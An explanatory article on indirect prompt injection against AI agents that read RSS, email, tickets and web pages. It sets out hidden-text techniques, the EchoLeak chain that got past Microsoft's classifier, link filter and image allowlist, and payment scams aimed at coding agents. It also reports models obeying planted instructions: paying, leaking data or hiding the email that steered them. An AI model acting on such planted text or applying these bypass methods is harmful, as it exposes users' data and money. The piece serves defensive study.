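# Prompt injection through RSS, email, tickets and threat intelligence feeds read by AI agents

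## What a feed-reading agent is and why text from outside can steer it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The attacker writes text that changes what the model does. In the indirect form, the attacker puts this text in a web page, an email or a support ticket instead of entering it into the software, and the model reads it while doing a job for someone else.

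This matters most for agents, which are language models that can call tools to send an email, query a database or run a command. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and explained why agents are harder to protect than chatbots. A chatbot takes one input and gives one output, so a filter on each is enough to cover it. An agent also keeps a memory, makes plans and uses privileged tools, and each of these gives an attacker more to exploit.

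Many agents read feeds, which are streams of outside items that software collects automatically. Examples include email, tickets, system logs, and RSS, the format in which blogs and news sites publish their latest entries. A company might run an agent every night to read new security advisories (notices in which software makers and researchers announce flaws), a shared mailbox that customers and suppliers write to, and the day's support tickets. By morning, the agent has used this material, most of it written by strangers, to write a briefing for the security staff and open tasks in the company's tracker, such as a reminder to update the mail server.

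### From a stranger's text to an action

The nightly agent depends on a six-step pipeline, a chain of programs that passes text to the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output.

1. Collect. A scheduled program downloads the new advisories, messages and tickets. It takes whatever has arrived since the night before.
2. Parse. Other code strips the formatting and turns web pages, emails and attachments into plain text. The result can differ from what a person would see on the screen, because a parser may pick up text that the page's author made invisible.
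3. Store. The text goes into a database or search index and may stay there for months. A sentence planted in March can surface in a June briefing.
4. Retrieve. For each question the software fetches the stored passages that match it best, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It matches by subject. An attacker who wants a passage to come up has to write about the right thing, and nobody checks whether the passage deserves trust.
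5. Put into the prompt. A template joins the company's instructions, the task and the fetched passages into one text and hands that text to the model.
6. Act. The model's output contains prose for the briefing and requests to use tools. The surrounding software carries out the requests with the company's own credentials.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) first described this route and named it indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker typed directly into the chat box. Greshake and colleagues built a mock chat application on OpenAI's GPT-4, gave it tools for web search, email, an address book and stored notes, and fed it prepared pages and messages. They also tested Bing Chat, a live Microsoft product, by letting its browser sidebar read pages with instructions hidden from human visitors.

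The planted instructions steered both systems. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a forbidden kind of prompt, but it did not block the same kind of prompt when it arrived inside a page. The paper reported single demonstrations without success rates, so it showed that the attack can work but not how often. The mock application was not connected to any real system, and an attempted attack on a code-completion tool was much less effective inside larger programs.

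### One stream of text

The problem starts when the template joins the company's text with text from a stranger's ticket. Until then, the software can distinguish the two sources, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes.

Developers use special tags to divide the sequence into roles: system text from the developer, user text from the person asking, and tool text for anything fetched from elsewhere. AI companies train their models to rank these sources. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, for instance, sets out a "Chain of Command" that gives each instruction an authority level. Models are supposed to treat tool text as information rather than as commands. But the tags are part of the same sequence as the text they label, and although models are trained to respect them, no mechanism forces them to.

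In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much models rely on role tags to identify the source of a text. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each of five role tags and trained a small classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the tags' effect on those activations. They then relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output and ran the classifier again. If the tags determined how the models represented the messages, the score for "user" should have dropped to about zero. It stayed between 76% and 88% across four models.

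The score also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% when the planted command scored least like user text to 70% when it scored most like it. So these models sort text largely by how it sounds, which the attacker controls. All four are mid-sized open models. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the leading models catch most older attacks, but attribute this to memorised attack patterns, which would be little help against a new attack.

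The same confusion occurs without an attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) gave 20 models 300 editing tasks, each with a pasted text and a stray remark from the user on the next line. Depending on the model, the remark ended up in the edited text in 7.7% to 66.7% of cases. For example, one user's comment about having barely slept became part of a technical question. Adding a blank line before the remark did not significantly improve any model's results. Putting explicit markers around the pasted text lowered the error rate for 19 of the 20 models, from 19% to 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6-sol.

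This is the reverse of injection, because the model mistook the user's words for data, but the same boundary between instructions and data is missing. The test also included no attacker trying to persuade the model to ignore the markers.

### Why the database cure does not carry over

Simon Willison, a software developer who has collected cases of prompt injection for years, recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that relies on the same sort of mix-up. In SQL injection, a visitor types a fragment of database code into a web form, such as in the name box. The website pastes the fragment into a query, and the database executes it.

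OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a standard guide for web developers, recommends parameterised queries. The programmer writes the whole command first, with an empty slot for the customer's name, and passes in the visitor's text separately. Because the command is already fixed, the database can only treat that text as a name to search for. Many people remember a different defence, escaping, in which the program puts a special character before each quotation mark so that the database reads the mark as part of the name and not as the end of it. The cheat sheet lists escaping last and strongly discourages it as fragile.

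Escaping gives some protection against SQL injection because SQL is a formal language in which particular characters end a value and begin a command. English has no such characters, and any sentence can serve as an instruction, even one that looks like a remark. Parameterised queries have no exact counterpart either, because an ordinary model has no input whose text it treats purely as data.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that the two attacks differ because a language model does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. Filters for known phrases fail because an attacker can endlessly reword the same request. In older security writing, a confused deputy is a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. David C prefers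 to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model, he argues, they should expect some attacks to succeed and limit what those attacks can reach.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved a version of this. Suppose someone sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text, a list of numbers, and must guess whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with even odds at the start. The lowest error rate that any method of guessing can reach is

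*P* = ½ × (1 − TV)

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distributions of trusted and untrusted representations differ. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the best possible guesser is still wrong 5% of the time, and it is never wrong only when TV is 1.

Some overlap is certain for single tokens, because the word "update" gets the same numbers whether the company or a stranger wrote it. Deeper in the network, where context has changed the numbers, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without proving it. This is the weak point in the argument, though measurements by Ye and colleagues suggest that the assumption holds for real models. The theorem rules out perfect prevention inside such a model, but it does not set a minimum failure rate.

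It also does not apply where a separate program outside the model decides which tool requests go through, or where the model's architecture keeps trusted and untrusted text apart. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, built an experimental model that goes some way towards such an architecture. Each token carries a number for its origin: 0 for the operator, 1 for the model's own earlier output, 2 for the user, and 3 for anything from outside. The network learns to reduce the influence of tokens marked 3 on what it writes.

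This defence is the closest equivalent so far to a parameterised query, and attacks on it almost never succeeded in the tests. But because the damping is learned, it isn't guaranteed to work the way a parameterised query is in a database. A company that rents its model from a vendor also can't rebuild the network, so it can only use the outside program.

### Orders and lies

David C illustrates injection with a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides an injected instruction in his CV, a line telling the model to approve him for interview. If another candidate listed a degree she never earned, that would be content poisoning, because her CV would contain a false statement for the model to repeat as fact but no instruction.

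The two need different defences. A model that never followed instructions in a CV would still pass on the false degree, because its job is to draw information from CVs. Similarly, a forged advisory could lead the nightly agent to report that an old version of some program is safe. The agent would do exactly what its owners asked, but the briefing would be wrong. Bad information can also spread like this without an attacker. Greshake and colleagues pointed to early search chatbots that had cited each other's mistakes.

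Fact-checking does not stop an injected instruction, because the instruction can strongly steer an assistant even when everything the assistant tells its user is true. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a provider added directions for the customer's AI assistant to the material about its own offer. The provider changed no facts about the offer and saw nothing about the customer. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the share of simulated customers who chose that offer rose by 34 to 77 percentage points across three test environments. The customers were language models, so the figures may not carry over to people.

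### What an attacker needs in order to steal data

How much harm an injected instruction does depends on what the agent can reach. For theft of data, Willison names three conditions, his "lethal trifecta":

- the agent has access to private data;
- it reads untrusted text, meaning text that an outsider could have written or altered;
- it has some way to send information out.

When all three hold, an attacker's text can direct the agent to look up private information and pass it on, which is called exfiltration. If any one is missing, this theft fails.

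The conditions are easy to meet by accident. A mailbox alone contains both private data and text from strangers. Data can leave through any web request, even one that loads an image or opens a link a person clicks, because the request's address can contain data. Willison cites a single connector for GitHub, a code-hosting site, that could read public issues (which anyone may file), read private code, and publish proposed changes.

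The nightly agent meets the first two conditions. It can also send data out if the briefing displays images from the web or the tracker emails a copy of each task to an outside contractor. Its owners might overlook these routes because the agent writes only a briefing and some internal tasks.

An agent with no way to send data out could still do harm, because the three conditions concern only data theft. Loop & Retry's *How indirect prompt injection actually happens* (2026), a post on a pseudonymous engineering blog, describes a hypothetical agent that sorts support tickets and can issue refunds. The attacker fills in the company's web form and hides a request for money in the complaint. The agent could grant it without any private data leaving the company.

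### Who can write to each feed

Greshake and colleagues observed that prompt injection takes less skill and money than most attacks on machine learning, and needs almost no knowledge of the model. The remaining difficulty is getting text into the feed.

| Feed | Who can write to it | Cost to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who has the address | One message |
| Support tickets and web forms | Customers, and often any visitor | A few minutes with a form |
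| Public issue trackers | Anyone with an account, usually free | A few minutes |
| Security logs | Anyone who can connect to a monitored system, since logs copy parts of what visitors send | One connection |
| Web pages | The site's owner, plus commenters and reviewers | Little for a new page; more to make it rank in searches |
| RSS | The publisher, guest authors, sometimes commenters | Little where the publisher takes outside posts; otherwise a break-in, or the time it takes to win subscribers |
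| Threat reports (accounts of attackers and their methods) | Security firms, independent researchers, members of sharing groups | A plausible blog post; for a closed group, membership or a stolen account |
| Internal document stores | Staff, and outsiders whose text the staff save | One document that an employee thinks worth keeping |

An agent may never read text that was easy to plant. An agent that runs every night receives a new email or ticket within a day, but it sees a web page only if a search returns it. Greshake and colleagues expected attackers to use search-engine optimization to raise their pages in the results.

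Attackers now hide instructions for AI agents in both web pages and emails. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Three months later, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another firm, Barracuda, had found phishing emails aimed at both the mailbox owner and the AI assistant that reads their email.

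## RSS feeds and scraped web pages

An RSS feed is a text file that a publisher keeps at a fixed web address and updates when it has something new. Subscribers' software downloads the file every hour or so and picks out the new entries, called items. Each item arrives under the publisher's name, even if someone else wrote it.

CraftedSignal published its security brief *AI Agent Data Theft via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) as an RSS item on May 12. The item contains the usual title, link, date, author's address, one-sentence description and full text with web formatting. Some feeds leave out the full text, and some add attachments such as podcast audio files.

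| Part of the item | What it contains | How an outsider's words can get in |
|---|---|---|
| Title | The headline | On forums and link-sharing sites, whoever posts the link writes it |
| Description | A summary or the opening lines | Quotations, guest authors |
| Full content | The whole article with its formatting | Quotations, guest authors, sometimes readers' comments |
| Link | The address of the web page | The page can contain anything, and can change after the item goes out |
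| Source | The feed from which an aggregator took the item | The original publisher chooses the name |
| Attachments | Addresses of audio files or transcripts | Whoever runs the feed chooses the address |

A news story that quotes an injection can put it into a feed without an attacker's involvement. When Google published a study of injected web pages in April, the technology news site Slashdot quoted one of the injections in its story, *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Any agent that summarised Slashdot's stories that day received the injection. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, tried to prevent this in *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026. The article opens with a note telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and ignore the commands it discusses, but the note can only help an agent that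 follows instructions in web pages.

Forums are easier for attackers to use because anyone with an account can post. The security firm Snyk audits agent "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that people add to their agents. Snyk's *rss-fetch* (2026) warned about a skill that reads feeds from Hacker News and Reddit. Snyk's *feed* (2026) gave a similar warning about a skill that reads security feeds from respectable publishers, including Snyk itself, because the skill passes the titles and descriptions straight to the model.

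If a blogger stops paying for a domain, someone else can buy it and put a feed at the old address. Subscribers' software will keep downloading the feed because it checks the address, not the owner. Someone who breaks into an active publisher's site can also reach its subscribers through the feed until the publisher finds out.

Aggregators, which merge many feeds into one, make it harder to tell who wrote an item. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59728* (2026) describes a flaw in a software package that websites use to produce feeds. The package copied the name of an item's original source into the feed without escaping the characters that mark where one element ends and another begins. Anyone who controlled that name could add elements that subscribers' software would read as the publisher's. Escaping those characters fixes the flaw, but the source name could still be an English sentence addressed to a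 model.

Many feeds carry only a summary, so the agent follows the link to get the article. By then, the page may differ from what the publisher saw. An address in a feed can also do harm before a model reads anything. OSV's *CVE-2026-53782* (2026) records a flaw in Summarize, a tool that could fetch podcast transcripts from addresses listed in a feed. Whoever controlled the feed could list an address inside the user's private network, and the tool would request it.

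### Text that readers never see

A browser applies a page's styling and skips comments in the code before it displays the page. A parser that prepares text for a model often doesn't render the page. It collects the text in each element of the source, including text that a browser would hide.

In December 2025, Unit 42 found a scam page advertising "military glasses", with hidden text that told AI ad-checkers to approve it. The page contained 24 injection attempts, and the attackers had labelled their methods in the code. They shrank text to zero size, placed it far off the edge of the screen, or coloured it white on white. They also put copies in parts of the code that hold settings instead of prose. A script assembled some of the text only after the page had loaded, so a scanner that read just the downloaded source would have missed it.

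Standard text extraction tools usually drop HTML comments, which are notes programmers leave in a page's code, but the comments reach the model if the pipeline passes on the raw HTML.

Invisible characters remain in text that someone copies and pastes by hand. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a report from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, warned about Unicode tags, characters that mirror ordinary letters. Most programs don't display them, but a model can still process them. Attackers also place zero-width characters between the letters of a visible word. The word looks normal to a person, but a filter searching for it no longer finds a match.

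*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) examined 15,387 injections on the web and found that 87% were invisible to visitors. About half were in HTTP headers, the technical information a web server sends ahead of the page. Many pipelines discard the headers, so those injections would never reach the model.

Unit 42, by contrast, found that visible text was the most common method, at 37.8%. Readers may still miss a visible injection, though. One of Unit 42's examples was in the footer of a fake betting site, where few people look.

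Hiding text is somewhat harder in a feed than on a web page. Feed items don't include the website's style sheet, and many feed readers remove styling for safety. A sentence hidden on the website may therefore be visible in a feed reader, but this doesn't help if only the agent reads the item.

### How many injections there are, and who plants them

Only Khodayari and colleagues published figures that can be used to calculate a rate of injections per page. They searched about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. More than half of the matches were false alarms, such as tutorials that quoted the phrases. After review, they confirmed injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about 8 per million. The rest of their 15,387 cases came from two services that scan the internet for servers.

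At that rate, an agent that read 300 random pages a night would come across an injected page a little less than once a year. But real agents don't read at random, and an attacker can target the searches they make. The count is a minimum, because the method misses unfamiliar wording, most other languages, and sites that show an injection only to AI agents.

The people who plant injections are mostly the owners of the sites. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had written 81% of them. Another 18% came from people who post on someone else's platform, for instance in job advertisements, and 2% from commenters and other users. The commonest aim, in 8,894 of all 15,387 cases, was to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce garbage. About 4,100 injections tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,100 tried to expose bots. Some 1,500 promoted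 a product, a person or a website. Only 13 tried to steal data. (An injection could count towards more than one aim.)

Security companies have looked for more harmful cases. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) also searched Common Crawl. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published the same month, describes pages found by the security firm Forcepoint. Zscaler reported two campaigns in July.

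| Source | Sample | How the team found the pages | Attackers' aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Several monthly Common Crawl snapshots of 2–3 billion pages each; no total for injections | Known phrases, then sorting by Google's Gemini model, then human review | Pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search promotion, keeping agents away; a few attempts at theft or deletion |
| Unit 42 | Palo Alto Networks' own web data; 12 cases described, no total | Its own detection systems | Irrelevant output (28.6%), destroying data (14.2%), getting past AI moderators (9.5%) |
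| Sewani | 10 live pages | Four trigger phrases | Payments, deleting files, stealing keys, blocking summaries, promotion |
| Zscaler | Two campaigns, 11 web domains | Not described | Payment for a fake licence; passing off a fake cryptocurrency site as the real one |

Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and news stories repeat this figure. It is a relative increase in one category, and Google did not publish the starting number, so it could mean a rise from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Google described the malicious injections as unsophisticated and mostly the work of individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. It saw no significant use of the advanced data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

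The company lists overlap, so their case counts can't be added together. Unit 42 and Sewani both list a page with instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and Unit 42 and Zscaler both list a site selling running shoes.

Sewani treated all ten of his pages as attacks, but several look like jokes. One contains an instruction to write a poem about corn, and another an instruction to repeat the word "cows". A third has the programmer's label "AI funnies", which Sewani suggested was cover in case anyone checked the code. He also took the shared wording across sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of their cases, but no evidence of coordination. People copying a famous phrase from one another would produce the same pattern.

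Zscaler described a payment scam aimed at coding agents. The attacker built a documentation site for a fake Python library and filled it with search terms that an agent might use when looking for help with an error. In hidden text, the attacker claimed that buying a $3 licence key would fix the error. The attacker repeated the claim in the structured data that websites provide for search engines. Some agents may trust this data more than ordinary text. The attacker's GitHub account linked to ten such sites.

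### Planted is not the same as obeyed

These collections all show that somebody wrote an instruction for an AI system to find. To test whether models would follow such instructions, Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise web pages containing 100 different injections. They supplied each page as plain text, as HTML code, as the server's full response, and as a snapshot of the page as a browser renders it. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%.

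Plain text was the riskiest form, at 3.9%, compared with 1.1% for both HTML and snapshots. Stripping the formatting, as the parser in the nightly agent's pipeline does, removes the signs that a passage was hidden, so the model receives it as ordinary page text. The rate for full server responses was only 0.2%, but about a quarter of those runs failed because the input was too long for some of the models.

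Small open models followed 8% of the plain-text injections, while the commercial models followed 0.6% of injections across all four forms. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. The models only had to write a summary, so the test did not measure whether an agent with tools would have acted on the injections.

Zscaler tested actions by building an agent that could browse and pay, with no spending limit, and running it against the fake documentation site in an isolated sandbox with no real money. Four of the 26 models made a payment: two Llama models from 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

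Two of the 26 models accepted the fake cryptocurrency site as genuine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given no other sources, and GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other sources that did not include the official site. No model accepted it when Zscaler also supplied the official site.

Reports of these sandbox payments made them look real. SecurityWeek's headline was *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments*, and an AI-generated entry in an OECD database of AI incidents, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), recorded financial losses. Zscaler identified no agent outside its own tests that had paid and no user who had lost money. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site asked for, and Zscaler thought they might come from earlier attacks. The site also showed its payment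 options to human developers. For the glasses advertisement, Unit 42 likewise knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on an ad-checker in use.

Researchers have nevertheless made current commercial assistants follow instructions in web pages. In August, according to The Hacker News' *New Cryptographic Context Injection Attack* (2026), the security firm Adversa AI got xAI's Grok to send a user's name, approximate location and prompts from the conversation to an outside server when the user had only asked it to summarize a page. In November, The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection* page reported that a malicious page could extract private conversations and stored memories from Meta's assistant, Muse, without triggering an approval prompt. Both were research demonstrations with no real victims. They show that a well-made injection can do far more than the typical one on the web,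 a stock phrase that models have seen many times.

### The record for RSS itself

No public report appears to describe a confirmed attack on an AI agent through an RSS item. *Prompt injection via RSS* (2026), an anonymous article, explains how a planted entry could make a summariser report a quiet week with no critical flaws, but it names no incident. Snyk warns that outsiders' text can reach the model, but doesn't claim that anyone has exploited this.

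Feeds have a longer record of carrying attacks on people's browsers. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-50346* (2024) describes a browser extension for reading feeds that let a malicious feed insert its own code into the extension's page. That code could trick the user into sending requests to other websites under the user's own login. Vulners' *Ech0's RSS feed renders unescaped tag names and raw-HTML markdown* (May 2026) reports a similar danger to subscribers of feeds produced by the program Ech0. The reports don't describe anyone exploiting these flaws, but they show that feed software has sometimes trusted what publishers send.

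Cases may be missing partly because of where people have looked. None of the web counts gives a separate figure for RSS items. A successful attack could also be hard to spot, because a briefing that leaves out one advisory looks like any other briefing.

The web figures apply only partly to feeds. RSS can carry an injection in the body of an article, but not one in an HTTP header. Site operators plant most of the injections on the web, but a company chooses its publishers and is unlikely to subscribe to a site that serves garbage to AI systems. The remaining sources are guest authors, forum users, hijacked domains and linked pages. Links probably matter most for the nightly agent, since a single item from a careful publisher can send it to a page that the publisher does not control.

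## Email assistants and email security scanners

The shared mailbox is the part of the nightly agent's pipeline that outsiders can write to most easily. Companies put such addresses on their websites and invoices so that strangers can write to them. Spam filters stop much of the junk, but an injection can be a few sentences of ordinary prose with no link or attachment. Sender authentication, which checks that a message comes from the domain it claims, doesn't stop an attacker who writes from their own domain.

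A mailbox also contains private material, such as contracts, salary letters and password-reset links. An assistant that answers questions about the mail reads this material alongside messages from strangers. Many office assistants can read data well outside the inbox. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, can draw on a company's OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations, according to the United Nations University (UNU).

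An email can contain text that its reader never sees. Many messages include both a plain-text version and a formatted version, and the sender can make the two differ. The mail program displays one, while an assistant may read the other. The tricks that hide text on web pages also work in formatted email. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) explains that whether the hidden words reach the model depends on how the tool extracts and prepares the message.

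*Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)* (Neely, 2026) describes a service launched in early November that gives agents their own email inboxes, which they can use to sign up for websites and reply to anyone. The service scores every incoming message for hostile intent before the agent reads it. Neely sees this scoring as an admission of how exposed such an inbox is.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented email attack on an AI assistant is EchoLeak, which exploited a flaw (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and the Office programs. Researchers at Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) later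 reconstructed the full attack chain from public material but did not reproduce the attack.

The attack started with a text-only email that read like a normal business request to the employee who received it. Nothing happened when it arrived, and the employee didn't need to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot's retrieval step fetched the attacker's email along with internal files and messages, and all of it went into the same prompt.

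The attacker's text directed Copilot to put the most sensitive details from that prompt into the web address of an image in its answer. When the chat window displayed the answer, it tried to load the image, and the request delivered the details to the attacker's server. The attacker had also asked Copilot not to mention the email, and the employee would have noticed at most a broken image.

Security researchers call such an attack zero-click because the victim doesn't have to open a message or follow a link. The attacker still depended on the employee asking Copilot a question that brought up the planted email. Ravia named the underlying problem an "LLM Scope Violation", in which text from outside the company led the model to use inside information that the sender had no right to see.

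Microsoft had expected something like this and had put safeguards at several points in the chain. The attack got past all of them.

| Safeguard | Purpose | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | To catch emails containing instructions for an AI system | The attacker worded the instructions as a request to the human recipient |
| Link filter | To remove outside links from Copilot's answers | The filter missed a less common way of writing a link |
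| List of approved image sources | To stop the chat window from loading images from unknown domains | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request |

An attack that used only the first two gaps would have required the employee to click a link in Copilot's answer. The image and the Teams service made that click unnecessary.

Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. The link filter and the list of approved sources follow fixed rules, so engineers can find the missing case and add it. The classifier is harder to fix because it has to recognise an instruction however an attacker words it, and the possible wordings are endless, as David C argued about filters for known phrases. Adir Gruss of Aim told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft had tried to block the attack at several points and failed "because AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface is so big".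 He thought a lasting fix would require a fundamental redesign.

According to Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, the attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the whole chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the company's files. Copilot can open only what the employee can open, so an attacker would have got more data by targeting a finance director than a new recruit.

Microsoft deployed its fix in May 2025 and published an advisory on June 11, the day Aim announced the discovery. Customers had nothing to install, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips the less common kind of link, and embedded images, from outside emails. They add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep external messages out of some of Copilot's work. If a company uses these options, Copilot can no longer use a supplier's email to answer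 a question.

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both rated it as exploitable over the network without an account or any action by the victim.

No customer is known to have lost data. Microsoft's advisory, copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists exploitation as "No", and Aim Security reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Aim also thought organisations using Copilot's default settings were very likely at risk until the fix. Outsiders can't easily check Microsoft's finding because the best evidence is in Microsoft's own logs. The employee would have seen almost nothing, and the stolen data would have left through a Microsoft service.

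Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. Researchers made the attack work on a real product, but no victim is known. Reddy and Gujral also list which defences would have stopped each step, but this analysis is theoretical because they ran no experiments.

A similar attack, ShadowLeak, worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web to answer long questions, when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email directed the agent to find sensitive information in the inbox and visit a web address that contained this information. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that, unlike in EchoLeak, the request came from the agent's own servers instead of the user's browser, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might have found no trace of the theft. OpenAI learned of the flaw in June 2025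 and fixed it in early August. As with EchoLeak, researchers demonstrated the attack, and no victims are publicly known.

Microsoft has since disclosed other flaws that could make Copilot reveal information. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists one from October 2025 with the same severity score, 9.3, and no known exploitation. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* covers another. Neither notice identifies email as the route, so they don't add to the evidence about attacks through email.

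### Text meant to deceive a scanner

Criminals have also sent emails containing prompt injections to real companies. Most known examples targeted security scanners rather than assistants. These scanners decide whether a message goes to the inbox, the junk folder or quarantine, and many now use language models or other machine learning to judge what a message is for.

An attacker who deceives an email scanner gets a malicious message delivered, but gains nothing more until a person opens an attachment or types a password into a fake login page. An email assistant works on messages that have already been delivered, and an attacker who steers it can make it write a false summary or, if it has the tools, take an action that nobody asked for.

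*Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, a product page from the email security vendor Sublime Security, calls injections "direct" if they steer an agent and "indirect" if they confuse a scanner, although both are indirect by the usual definition.

An early example dates from September 6, 2025. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reports that the security firm StrongestLayer found an email posing as an invoice from the travel site Booking.com. The attacker had included an instruction, hidden from human readers, for a language model to classify the email as benign. The hidden text also supplied the desired assessment, which described a standard invoice notice with a low risk. Around it, the attacker placed irrelevant remarks in several languages, probably to confuse filters that check a message's language.

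The attachment exploited Follina, a Windows flaw from 2022, to run the attacker's code and download another file, which contained a second injection. The attacker seems to have expected AI tools to examine the malware as well as the email.

SC Media wrote that the attacker used injections to "bypass" AI scanners, but the article does not name any scanner that let the email through. The sample is clear evidence that the attacker tried to bypass them, but not that the attempt succeeded. StrongestLayer's co-founder, Muhammad Rizwan, told the magazine that security tools are often better protected than general chatbots but remain susceptible to the same attacks.

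It is often unclear whether hidden text in an email was intended as prompt injection. In TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, a researcher described a phishing email with hidden text that closely resembled instructions for an AI model. He thought this strongly suggested prompt injection, but he could not rule out random filler or a false flag.

Most of the attempts that Sublime sees contain no instructions. In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime described two examples. The first was a fake notice that the recipient's cloud storage was about to expire, into which the attacker had pasted the small print of a real Adidas newsletter in zero-size text. The second was a health insurance scam that included a passage from an online romance novel in a colour almost identical to the background.

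The attackers presumably chose these texts because similar ones are common in ordinary mail. A scanner that assesses all the words in a message might classify it as harmless because so much of the text is. Bertiger and Wescott think this could work if the hidden text is rich enough and the other warning signs are weak enough, but it failed in both cases. Sublime's software flagged the storage scam because of signs that the newsletter text did not change: brand imitation, urgent wording, suspicious links and a first-time sender.

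It is debatable whether this is prompt injection, because the hidden newsletter contains no instructions for the scanner and everything in it may be true. It's closer to content poisoning, because the attacker wants the software to reach a wrong conclusion while doing its normal job. Spammers were already doing this twenty years ago, when they padded their messages with innocent words to get past statistical filters.

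Bertiger and Wescott report that less than 1% of what they saw was what they call the "headline form" of injection, an attempt to push an AI system outside its limits. They don't give the total behind this percentage. They suggest that this form is rare partly because developers of AI tools now defend against injection by default, so attackers have turned to subtler methods, and partly because few companies have given an agent control of a mailbox. They expected attacks on such agents to stay rare until more companies did so.

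A month later, two of their colleagues, Scholten and Filar (2026), confirmed in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections Sublime was seeing were attempts to get a benign verdict. They also found an exception, a phishing campaign that looked more like the published research demonstrations. The attackers used hacked business accounts to send links to a shared document, which led to a fake page for stealing passwords. They placed a passage that imitated a browser assistant's internal data below a long blank space.

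The passage was partly in the first person, as if an AI model were already explaining how it used this data, and included a statement that the model ignored embedded commands. Scholten and Filar believe the attackers wanted a scanner's model to mistake the passage for its own reasoning and overlook the phishing link. They acknowledge that the attackers might also have used the fake data to track the campaign. Alternatively, the attackers may have written the email with a browser assistant and pasted in some of its background text by mistake. Sublime's scanner flagged the emails as malicious, and the company did not report that the passage had fooled any scanner.

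Padding emails with hidden harmless text, known as text salting, is far more common than injecting commands. In July 2026 Barracuda reported more than a million phishing emails that used it (Underhill, 2026, *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting*). An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) described this as a failure of AI defences. But the figure is the number of emails sent by the attackers that Barracuda identified. It doesn't show how many got past a scanner because of the hidden text.

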